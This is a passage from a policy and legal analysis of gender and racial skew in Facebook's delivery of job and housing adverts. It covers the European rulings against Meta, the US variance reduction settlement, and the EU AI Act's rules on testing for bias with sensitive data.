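In a hypothetical example, a garage bids €2 per click on an advert for a mechanic, and the advert's quality score is 0.01. The model predicts a 1.5% chance of a click from each man and a 1% chance from each woman, so the advert is worth 0.04 in an auction for a man's attention and 0.03 in an auction for a woman's. If the best rival advert is worth 0.035, the garage's advert is shown to all of the men and none of the women. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 15 men and 10 women would have clicked, so no women see the advert even though they make up 40% of the interested people. Real predictions and rival adverts vary from person to person, so the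 gap is less extreme, but an auction can still turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a large difference in who sees a job.

Competition can have the same effect even when predicted interest is equal. If shops pay more to reach women, the best rival advert might be worth 0.045 for women and 0.035 for men, so an advert worth 0.04 for everyone would again reach only men.

### Tests without targeting

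Early complaints about Facebook were about the targeting options it gave advertisers. In 2016 ProPublica placed housing adverts that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". To settle several lawsuits, Facebook later stopped letting US advertisers target housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) were the first to show that ad delivery can skew an audience even when the targeting is neutral. They spent more than $8,500 on dozens of campaigns. The US housing department had sued Facebook, blaming delivery as well as targeting, and Facebook had just replied that the department had "no evidence" for its claim about delivery.

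In the first test, the same advert ran for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at the smallest budgets and less than 45% at the largest. This fits the theory that advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions for women's attention because it costs more.

The researchers then kept the budget fixed and changed the content. An advert for bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When they swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, but men's and women's click rates hardly changed.

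To find out whether viewers' reactions or Facebook's software caused the skew, researchers made the pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square but a computer could still read the image data. Among all US users, the transparent pictures with stereotypically masculine content reached an audience that was about 60% male, against 45% for the feminine ones. People cannot react differently to white squares that look the same, so Facebook must have classified the pictures automatically and used the result to choose the audience.

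Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, linking to real vacancies. All the adverts targeted the same audience, used the same bidding strategy and ran for the same 24 hours. The adverts for lumberjacks reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Because the adverts faced the same competitors, the price of showing adverts to women could not explain the difference. The researchers cannot say how Facebook delivers job adverts in general, because they measured only their own, which they had set to attract clicks.

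Global Witness, a British campaign group, repeated the exercise in Europe in 2022 and 2023. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them neutral wording and pictures, and paid Facebook to show them without targeting either sex. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that in France, women were 93% of the people who saw an advert for a preschool teacher and 6% of those who saw one for a mechanic. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, pooled across all the countries tested, the audience was 90.9% men for typically male jobs and 78.6% women for typically female ones. The German group AlgorithmWatch had found similar patterns in Germany and Switzerland.

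These tests were simpler than those of 2019 and did not separate the effects of price and prediction. A complaint about discrimination doesn't need that separation, because Meta runs both the auction and the predictions. The tests could also cover only sex and age, since Facebook does not tell advertisers the ethnic origin of an advert's viewers. Ali and colleagues had worked around this with North Carolina's voter register, but their method works only where a public register records race. They uploaded lists of white voters from some regions and black voters from others, so that Facebook's regional figures showed the racial makeup of each advert's audience.

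### The Dutch ruling

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether Meta discriminated by sex and age. The Institute ruled on 18 February 2025, in Opinion 2025-17.

It first had to decide whether equal treatment law applied to a platform that only displays other companies' vacancies. It held that showing job adverts to Facebook users is a service, and that service providers must not discriminate. Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook in Europe, was therefore responsible for how the adverts were delivered, whatever the employers had intended. This matters because an employer with neutral targeting may not know that its advert hardly reaches women, although Facebook's statistics would let it check.

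The Institute then accepted Global Witness's tests as enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta had to disprove, even though the complainants had seen neither the model nor its data. Anyone with an advertising account can run this kind of test by buying an advert and checking how many men and women saw it, but a refused borrower has difficulty producing similar evidence.

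Meta did not disprove the presumption. It acknowledged that its algorithm can use data on users' sex, and it did not refute the claim that using them could promote stereotypes. In an interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, said Meta had listed age, interests, location and sex among the data that determine who sees which advert. The model also learns from clicks. If men have clicked on adverts for mechanics more often than women, it will show such adverts to more men, and most of the new clicks will then come from men.

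The Institute concluded that Meta has a duty of care. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, describes this as a duty to monitor how far the algorithm stereotypes people and take measures to neutralise it. Meta had not shown that it did so. The Institute found no age discrimination, though Global Witness had also measured differences between age groups. It also pointed out that the GDPR requires fair processing of personal data, a link between data protection and anti-discrimination law that Hacker had proposed in 2018.

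Calling the discrimination indirect is questionable, because a model that takes a user's sex into account is hardly neutral. A claimant could argue that the discrimination is direct, which would leave Meta almost no room to justify it. But the complainants had asked about indirect discrimination, and outside tests could show only the model's effect, not how much weight it gave to sex.

HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* (2025) reported that the Institute had ordered Meta to change its algorithm. That overstates the Institute's powers, because its rulings are not legally binding and it cannot impose fines. Even so, a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, cites an evaluation in which more than three quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination led to measures. That average may be a poor guide to how Meta will respond,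 because the company argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Global Witness calls this a habit in *Courts Push Back On Meta's Legal Strategy*. Meta had contested the local court's jurisdiction in every content moderation claim the group found against it outside the United States and Ireland over three years.

### The French decision

In France, Global Witness and women's rights organisations, including the Fondation des Femmes, complained to the Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority that handles discrimination complaints. In its decision of 10 October 2025, the authority found that Meta's system for distributing job adverts "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translation from HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*) and called this indirect discrimination on the basis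 of sex.

The Défenseur sent its decision to Meta's Irish subsidiary and Facebook France. It recommended that they make the display of job adverts non-discriminatory and gave them three months to report what they had done, according to NDTV's copy of a Reuters report. The recommendation was weaker than the Finnish Tribunal's prohibition, which carried the threat of a fine. Neither the Dutch nor the French body set a limit on how uneven an advert's audience may be, so Meta would have had to choose its own measure of success.

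### Meta's defence

Meta told the Défenseur that its software is meant to show each advert to the people most interested in it. Meta compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one.

The defence has some force. Men and women may well differ, on average, in how often they click on adverts for mechanics, and an employer who pays to show the advert to uninterested people gets fewer applicants for the same money. Ali and colleagues accept that delivering adverts by predicted interest can be said to work as intended for entertainment. In one of their tests, the audience was 80% white for a country music advert and 13% white for a hip-hop advert.

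The magazine is a poor comparison, though. Its readers chose it, and a gardener who wants to see the sports adverts can buy a copy. If Facebook doesn't show a woman an advert for a mechanic's job, she would have to know that the advert existed and look for it in Meta's public archive. The model's prediction about her is also based largely on what other people did, much as the Finnish lender judged its applicant by other people's debts. In the garage example, the ten women who would have clicked are as interested as the fifteen men.

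Adverts do not always reach the people most interested in them. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lambrecht and colleagues in which adverts for education in science and technology reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click. Clicks are also a weak guide to who should see a job advert because, as Bannor pointed out, a user's profile does not show whether the person is suitable or qualified.

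Meta could argue instead that its audiences resemble the existing workforce. If few mechanics are women, few women may be looking for such work. But the make-up of the workforce partly reflects earlier exclusion, and a model that reproduces this pattern makes it harder to change. The Dutch Institute required Meta to investigate its system, not to show every advert to equal numbers of men and women. Meta would have had a stronger case if it had presented measurements of how much of the gap came from users' own interests.

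### After the rulings

Meta's public statements dealt mostly with targeting. A spokesperson quoted by MediaLaws said the company does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender, which the complainants had not disputed. According to Bannor's interviewer, Facebook introduced that restriction in the United States and later extended it to Canada and the EU. Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) that the company rejected the French decision on 4 November 2025 and said it was "assessing our options".

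The Défenseur's three-month deadline passed in early 2026. In the October 2026 interview, Bannor called the Dutch ruling a precedent, the first time a big technology company in Europe had to answer under a national equal treatment law, but did not mention any change to Meta's algorithm. According to Anadolu Ajansı's interview, the complainants had also gone to the data protection authorities of both countries, but Bannor did not mention a decision by either. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, was not a party to either case.

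### The American remedy

In the United States, the government had sued Meta over housing adverts. The two sides settled in June 2022, according to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also stopped offering housing advertisers its Special Ad Audience tool and agreed to build a "variance reduction system" to correct sex and race disparities in the delivery of housing adverts.

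The system needs a rough estimate of an audience's make-up by sex and race. It uses the sex people entered in their profiles and estimates the probability of each race from surnames and postcodes, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 60% of Americans with a certain surname are black and 40% are white, and that a postcode contains one in 1,000 of the country's black residents and three in 1,000 of its white ones. Multiplying each surname share by the matching rate per 1,000 gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for black and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for white, so a person with that surname in that postcode has a 0.6/1.8, or 33%, chance of being black. The estimate is often wrong about one person but can be useful for a large audience, where many of the errors cancel out.

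Next, the system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the adverts those people saw. Its delivery ratio is its share of the times that Meta showed this particular advert. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences between the two:

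variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If women have an eligible ratio of 50%, the French advert for a preschool teacher, with 93% women, would have a variance of about 43%, and the advert for a mechanic would have one of 44%. The variance is the share of showings that Meta would have to move from one group to the other to close the gap.

Finally, the system repeatedly measures an advert's variance while the advert runs and multiplies the advertiser's bid by a factor that makes the advert more or less likely to win. The part that chooses the factor receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. A model trained on past adverts predicts whether a higher or lower bid will reduce the variance. In effect, the summary serves as a proxy for sex or race, used here to correct a disparity.

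In the garage example, a factor of 1.3 for women would raise the advert's value from 0.03 to 0.036, just enough to beat the rival at 0.035. A factor of 0.8 for men would lower it from 0.04 to 0.034. That would also end the gap, but neither men nor women would see the advert.

Meta and the department agreed targets for how many housing adverts must stay within certain limits:

| Limit on the variance | Adverts shown at least 300 times | Adverts shown at least 1,000 times |
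|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks the results every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, though the department had to consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, runs no adverts of its own and receives no information on costs. It can therefore catch arithmetic errors but has little means of detecting wrong totals.

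### What researchers measured

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running identical adverts with and without it. They couldn't switch it off for real housing adverts, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them as housing. So they took adverts for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and finance, and labelled one copy of each as housing to turn the system on.

Without the system, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratio by averaging the adverts that ran with the system on, which makes those adverts look close to the target almost by construction. But adverts for golf and for hair products, which normally reach very different people, also ended up with similar audiences. The estimation method does not explain this, so it is good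 evidence that the system works on race. The test provides little evidence about how the system would handle a gap between the sexes of more than 40 points, because the variance by sex was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 cases.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which it had no legal targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as housing, its audience was 43% to 44% black. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, the audience was 55% to 60% black, close to the 60% to 65% without any correction, and the variance stayed above 10%. This test used a single advert, repeated three times, and measured only race, but it suggests the voluntary version was much weaker than the one under court supervision.

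Across all 36 pairs, Meta's system also reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.8% on average and raised advertisers' cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product advert, fewer people in both groups saw it. EU law generally rejects such levelling down, so a European version would need a safeguard against it. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the total number of showings not fall. They also tried dividing an advert's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

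One weakness of the settlement's targets is that they count showings rather than the people who see an advert. If Meta shows a job advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance is zero where the eligible ratio is 50%. The targets also give every advert equal weight, so Meta could meet them with small adverts and leave the largest uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using almost 33,000 political adverts, assuming that housing adverts are similarly distributed. The targets allow 19% of adverts to exceed the 10% limit for race, and the largest 19% of the political adverts accounted for 79% of all showings. The researchers do not claim that Meta left the largest adverts uncorrected, but the targets would not prevent it.

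The baseline is also a problem for job adverts because it consists of the people who fit the advertiser's own targeting. If a garage advertises only to people who follow car racing, the system would reproduce the proportion of women among them.

When the two sides agreed on the targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then, or whether it ever offered it in Europe. Neither Bannor nor the complainants' lawyers mention such an offer. If Meta had extended the US version for job adverts to Dutch and French users, they would have received a system that had no binding targets and hardly changed who saw the advert in its only outside test.

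## The EU AI Act's rules on testing for bias and using sensitive data

Meta's American system for correcting who sees an advert starts by estimating users' race. A European company that wanted to copy it would first need a legal ground for making those estimates. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories of personal data", which are data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation or a few similar matters. It prohibits organisations from processing such data, with only a short list of exceptions.

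The ban protects people from discrimination, because an employer who doesn't know an applicant's religion can't hold it against them. But software can still disadvantage a group through proxies, and an organisation will struggle to notice this unless it compares results between groups. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that many methods for tackling discrimination in AI assume that organisations hold sensitive data, although many organisations may lack it because they obey data protection law.

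Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer can compare men's and women's results under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Comparing results by ethnic origin or disability is more difficult, because ethnic origin is a special category and disability usually counts as health data, which is also a special category.

### What the GDPR allows by itself

A recruiter who uses software to rank CVs may want to know whether it ranks applicants from an ethnic minority lower. The recruiter could ask applicants for their ethnic origin and their explicit consent to use it. But consent is valid only if people are free to refuse, and someone who wants the job may not feel free to. The GDPR also has an exception for data that an employer needs for its duties under employment law, but it applies only if a law imposes such a duty. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) concludes that recruiters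 will rarely meet the GDPR's conditions in practice.

The GDPR also has an exception for a "substantial public interest", which surely includes preventing discrimination. But a recruiter can rely on it only if an EU or national law permits the processing and lays down safeguards.

In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that the ban on processing special category data also covers data that someone could use to infer a person's sexual orientation, such as the name of their partner. So a recruiter that estimated candidates' ethnic origin from their surnames, as Meta does with race in the United States, would probably be processing special category data even if it never asked for their ethnic origin.

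The case for a new exception is that without one, even a well-meaning recruiter can't find out whether it discriminates. An authority that asks for figures will find that none exist, and a rejected applicant has to prove a pattern of discrimination without any records of it.

One argument against collecting sensitive data to test for bias is that doing so can cause harm. A file that lists applicants by ethnic origin or sexual orientation can leak, and a dishonest employer could use it for the discrimination it was supposed to detect. Others might use bias testing as a pretext for gathering data they want for something else. Many people also don't want a company to hold such facts about them, however carefully it handles them. And the benefit is uncertain, because measuring a bias doesn't oblige anyone to correct it, and corrections can fail, as Amsterdam's did.

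Strict limits on access, reuse and storage address much of the concern about using sensitive data to test for bias, but not the objection of someone who does not want to be classified at all. Whether to override that refusal depends on how strong other people's interest in fair treatment is.

### What providers of high-risk systems must examine

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. The main list, in Annex III, includes software used in recruitment, education, credit, welfare and policing. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, rather than on the deployer, which uses it. In the recruiter's case, the software company is the provider and the recruiter is the deployer.

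Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The article places particular emphasis on systems whose outputs influence later inputs, as happens when police forecasts send officers back to the same neighbourhood. If a high-risk system contains no trained model, these duties apply only to the test data.

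*It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis, reads the duty to mitigate bias as requiring more than technical fixes, but notes that it concerns what goes into the algorithm. This limits the duty, because a CV screener trained on carefully balanced data can still reject more people from one group due to the features it uses or the cut-off its user sets. Other articles of the Act fill part of this gap. Deman (2026), in a Stanford working paper, treats the risk management system required by Article 9, including its testing procedure, as part of the Act's regulation of algorithmic bias.

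Neither article specifies a fairness measure or how large a difference is too large. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds among the open challenges, along with gaps in the data needed to measure bias.

### Article 4a and its six conditions

The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems a narrow permission to process special categories of data when they looked for bias. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisation must meet all six of these conditions as well as the GDPR's other rules:

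1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
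5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its GDPR records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Only the second paragraph is new. It gives the same permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. It also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

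| | Must examine data for bias under Article 10 | May use special categories under Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes, once the duty applies | Yes |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | No | Yes |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system | No | Yes |

In the preamble, lawmakers consider bias detection a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination, and they intend Article 4a to be the law that the GDPR's exception requires. They also note that a deployer's own actions can cause bias, and that systems outside the high-risk class can do harm. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences and shuts some groups out.

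The article covers only AI. A public body that selects files by fixed rules that don't count as AI would need another legal ground to use data on ethnic origin when testing those rules under the Dutch technical agreement on profiling. It may therefore be easier to protect claimants from bias in a trained model than from bias in a simple checklist.

### A recruiter tests a CV screener

Suppose the recruiter receives 1,000 applications, and its staff suspect that the screener favours the ethnic majority. As a deployer, the recruiter may rely on the second paragraph of Article 4a, but it has to start with non-personal data. It can submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If the screener scores the CVs differently depending on the name, the recruiter has evidence of bias without having asked anyone about their origin.

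If the scores are the same after names are swapped, the screener may still be using proxies, such as foreign degrees or gaps in employment. The test can't reveal this because the invented CVs don't show how such facts are spread among real applicants. This gives the recruiter a reason to use real data, which it should record. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions for using sensitive data into a checklist, which includes whether the organisation has clearly justified why anonymised or synthetic data could not achieve equivalent results.

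The recruiter sends applicants a separate form. Article 4a permits the recruiter to use the answers but doesn't oblige anyone to give them. Say 600 people reply, and the recruiter stores their answers under codes, in a database that the screener and the hiring staff can't open. Two analysts can open it, and a log records each time they do. If the marketing department later asked for the list, the recruiter would have to refuse. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers a similar scenario and concludes that reusing the data for advertising would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR.

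The screener selected 180 of the 450 majority applicants who replied (40%) and 45 of the 150 minority applicants (30%), an impact ratio of 0.75. The gap of ten percentage points has a margin of error of almost nine points, so the difference is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about one point to 19.

The fourth condition prevents the recruiter from passing the applicants' ethnic origin to the software company, which built the model and would have to correct it. The recruiter can send totals instead, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who examined its welfare model, provided that the groups are large enough to hide individuals. The software company can then see that there is a problem but can't search the data for the cause. The recruiter may also want an independent auditor, but the article doesn't specify whether a contractor who works on the recruiter's instructions is another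 "party".

The checklist asks for a defined retention period and for logs that prove the answers were deleted. But the recruiter can't be sure that a correction has worked until it has tested the screener on new applicants, and by then it may have had to delete the old answers. It can keep the totals, but to go on monitoring the screener it will need a new form, new answers and a new justification each time.

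A recruiter could test for bias using sensitive data, but it would need analysts, a secure database and a lawyer. A recruiter that decides not to test would breach neither Article 10 nor Article 4a, and it would have no figures that an applicant could use against it in court.

### Objections to the wider permission

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. They asked lawmakers to confine the extension to situations where bias could do sufficiently serious harm, but did not oppose it outright. The adopted text covers only bias likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. This limits the extension somewhat, but almost any system that ranks people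 could meet the condition.

The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents persons with disabilities, objects more strongly. EDF's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* accepts that organisations must find and correct bias, but criticises Article 4a for letting them use sensitive data without consent and judge for themselves when they need it, how much they need and whether they have kept to the limits. The briefing says that industry, not civil society, pushed for the change, and that the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions warned against normalising large-scale collection of sensitive data. More than 80 children's rights and family organisations and experts wanted children's data excluded, but the final article does not exclude it.

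EDF's most concrete worry is that "correction" can include training a product on more sensitive data. Speech recognition often needs recordings of people with atypical speech, and sign language software needs videos of faces and bodies. If a product misunderstands these people, correcting the bias may require training it on more recordings of them. The company then has a better product, but the people who supplied the recordings have no say and are not paid. Article 4a makes the company delete the recordings afterwards, but their effect on the model remains. The strict necessity requirement does little to prevent this, because the training may be necessary.

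In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position from digital rights groups including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, EDRi doubts that pseudonymisation protects detailed records, since AI tools can increasingly work out whom they describe. In the recruiter's file, someone's age, degree and last three employers could identify them even if a code replaced their name. EDRi also argues that authorities will find it harder to notice misuse of systems outside the high-risk class, because these are exempt from most of the Act's requirements.

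The gap is narrower than EDRi suggests, because the GDPR still applies to every organisation that relies on Article 4a. A data protection authority can demand the records that the sixth condition requires, inspect the database and impose a fine. But organisations do not have to tell the authority about a test, so it will usually investigate only after a complaint or a leak. Requiring them to notify the authority of each test would have answered much of EDF's objection, with little extra work for honest organisations.

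EDF's argument about consent is harder to accommodate, and it isn't clear that lawmakers should have accepted it. If only willing people are counted, a test may miss those with most reason to fear discrimination, who may also be the least willing to state their origin on a form. Overriding their refusal would improve the figures. Consent is hardly an issue for the recruiter, who knows only what applicants choose to write. It matters far more for a hospital, an insurer or a welfare office, which already holds health data collected for another purpose.

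### The permission came before the duty

Providers have been able to use Article 4a since the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duty to examine data for bias was due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the same regulation postponed it, along with the other main requirements for these systems, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers said the postponement was needed because technical standards and national authorities were late, and that making Article 4a available earlier would let providers prepare.

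Many systems will remain exempt even after the rules start to apply in December 2027. The rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date, and selling one unit beforehand exempts every later copy of the same type and model. A company that sells its first CV screener in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting Article 10. EDRi warns that this rewards companies for rushing products out before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a welfare office's software, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

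Discrimination law and the GDPR apply in the meantime, as they did to the Finnish lender and to Meta. For 16 months or longer, though, the Act will not require the software's maker to check for bias before it affects applicants.

### The draft standard on bias

European standards are meant to turn Article 10 into requirements that engineers can carry out. They are voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. The Journal cited the first, on quality management, on 14 October 2026. According to *European standards supporting the AI Act*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission requested a separate standard on bias, prEN 18283, to support the rules on data. Their committee circulated a working draft in March 2026, and the European Trade Union Confederation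 had five weeks to send proposals. A later draft opened for public comment in October.

Napolitano describes what the October draft asks of a provider:

- It identifies the groups at risk, starting from the grounds in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- It chooses a measure of bias for each risk and justifies the choice.
- It fixes its error tolerances before testing.
- It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

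The Charter's list of protected grounds includes social origin, property, birth and language, which the EU's equality directives leave out. A provider that starts from the Charter would therefore at least have to consider whether its screener disadvantages poorer applicants.

The draft accepts that no system can satisfy all measures at once, and lets the provider choose among them. In Napolitano's example, 50 of 100 candidates with blue shoes and 20 of 100 with red shoes are qualified. A tool that recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group, and nobody else, has an impact ratio of 0.4. A tool that recommends 30 people from each group achieves parity, but only by including at least ten unqualified people with red shoes. Whether either tool passes depends on which measure the provider wrote into the profile and how well it justified that choice.

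Fixing the tolerances in advance prevents a provider from looking at the gap first and then deciding that it is acceptable. The draft also reverses the usual presumption by making the provider show that a system is acceptable. Suppose the software company corrects the recruiter's screener, sets a tolerance of five percentage points and tests it on another 450 majority and 150 minority applicants. The screener selects 38% of the majority applicants and 36% of the minority applicants. An ordinary significance test would give no evidence of bias. But the margin of error is about nine points, so the true gap could be as large as 11 points, and the company hasn't shown that it is below five. To show that with a measured gap of two points, the company would need to test about 2,000 people in each group.

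Good evidence of fairness therefore requires a lot of sensitive data, but Article 4a allows only what is strictly necessary. The standard could resolve this conflict in the provider's favour, since a company that has to prove its gap is small can argue that it needs the larger dataset. Larger datasets would also make EDF's concerns more pressing.

The draft's official scope, as given in the German edition of DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Discrimination law doesn't depend on what a company wants. If the company's specification treats a long commute as a legitimate reason for a lower score, the resulting ethnic disparity might not count as unwanted, but a court could still find it unlawful. The Charter list supports the opposite reading, and the final text will have to make clear which prevails.

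Lawmakers have left these choices to committees that few outsiders can follow. *Standardised bias?* discusses whether standards bodies can legitimately decide matters of fundamental rights and whether the task is feasible. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions, addressed the process of developing the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

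### Who sees the bias profile

Only the provider and the authorities have access to the system's bias profile. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, can demand the technical documentation, and equality bodies can request it through them. The recruiter gets only the instructions for use, which should say, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. A rejected applicant receives neither document, and, as Napolitano points out, people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose, why, or what bias it considers acceptable.

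New York's law requires a crude ratio to be published online but doesn't require any justification, while the European draft requires reasons and tolerances to be recorded in a file. An applicant in New York who finds an audit can at least quote it in a complaint.

### Impact assessments, the register and explanations

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, lenders that score individuals and companies that price life and health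 insurance. Most private employers and recruiters are exempt, so the recruiter with the CV screener would only have to do the GDPR's data protection impact assessment.

Since the 2026 changes, a deployer may copy parts of its data protection assessment into its fundamental rights impact assessment, or refer to them. EDRi considers this reasonable where the two really overlap, but fears that organisations will point to the older document and skip the rest. It says that most data protection assessments concentrate on security in practice, and that some harms come from automating a decision rather than from personal data. Much depends on the questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office is preparing. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments on the draft. Article 27 doesn't oblige a deployer to consult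 the people affected. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) includes participation in its method, but it is unofficial advice for EU-funded researchers.

An EU database will list high-risk systems. Providers will register their products there, and public authorities will register which ones they use, along with a summary of their impact assessment. A welfare claimant could find out that their municipality uses a particular model and what risks the municipality identified. A job applicant could find out that a CV screener exists, but not which employers use it.

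The register also covers systems in high-risk areas that their providers have judged not to be high-risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human decision. Systems that profile people can't be exempted this way, a rule that should cover software that scores applicants. The Commission had proposed dropping this registration requirement. Lawmakers kept it, but removed the provider's summary of its reasons and the list of countries where it sells the system. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but researchers and campaigners, who exposed the problems with Facebook's job adverts, can't. Lawmakers described the cut as simplification, but providers must write the assessment anyway, and adding a short summary takes little extra work.

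Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system from the Annex III list and the decision significantly and, in their view, adversely affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant might learn that the screening system put her in the bottom half, that a two-year gap in her employment counted against her and that nobody read her CV. That could reveal a mistake about her, but it would not tell her how often the system rejects other women or other people of her ethnic origin, and a claim of indirect discrimination depends on that comparison. Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system were, so applicants may have difficulty relying on it before December 2027.

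### Providers who assess themselves

Most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance. Only some biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, may need an outside assessor before sale. The provider of the CV screener chooses the groups, the measure and the tolerance, runs the tests, and declares that the product conforms.

There are reasonable arguments for self-assessment. The provider knows its system best, outside assessors are scarce, and a company that signs a false declaration gives authorities evidence against it and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. New York's use of independent auditors, one of whom tested a tool on randomly generated scores, doesn't show that outsiders solve the problem. But self-assessment depends on the chance of inspection, and lawmakers cited delays in setting up the Act's national authorities as a reason for postponing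 the rules.

The scope of the tests may matter more than who runs them. The draft standard requires providers to test their data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. Amsterdam's welfare model looked fair on past applications but not on new ones. The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans. If the template requires results by group, the provider of a CV screener will have to find out what happens to real applicants, and its customers will need to rely on Article 4a to share that information.

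## Cooperation between data protection authorities and equality bodies

Most providers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance with the EU AI Act, so people who suspect discrimination still depend on an outside authority to investigate. Data protection authorities and equality bodies can both do this, but neither has everything the job requires:

| | Data protection authority | Equality body |
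|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Enforces data protection law, chiefly the GDPR | Promotes equal treatment, helps victims, investigates and, in some countries, rules on cases |
| Access to code and data | Can demand information, enter premises and inspect systems | Depends on national law, and often on what the parties submit |
| Technical staff | Many employ some specialists or hire outside researchers | Usually stronger in law than in computing |
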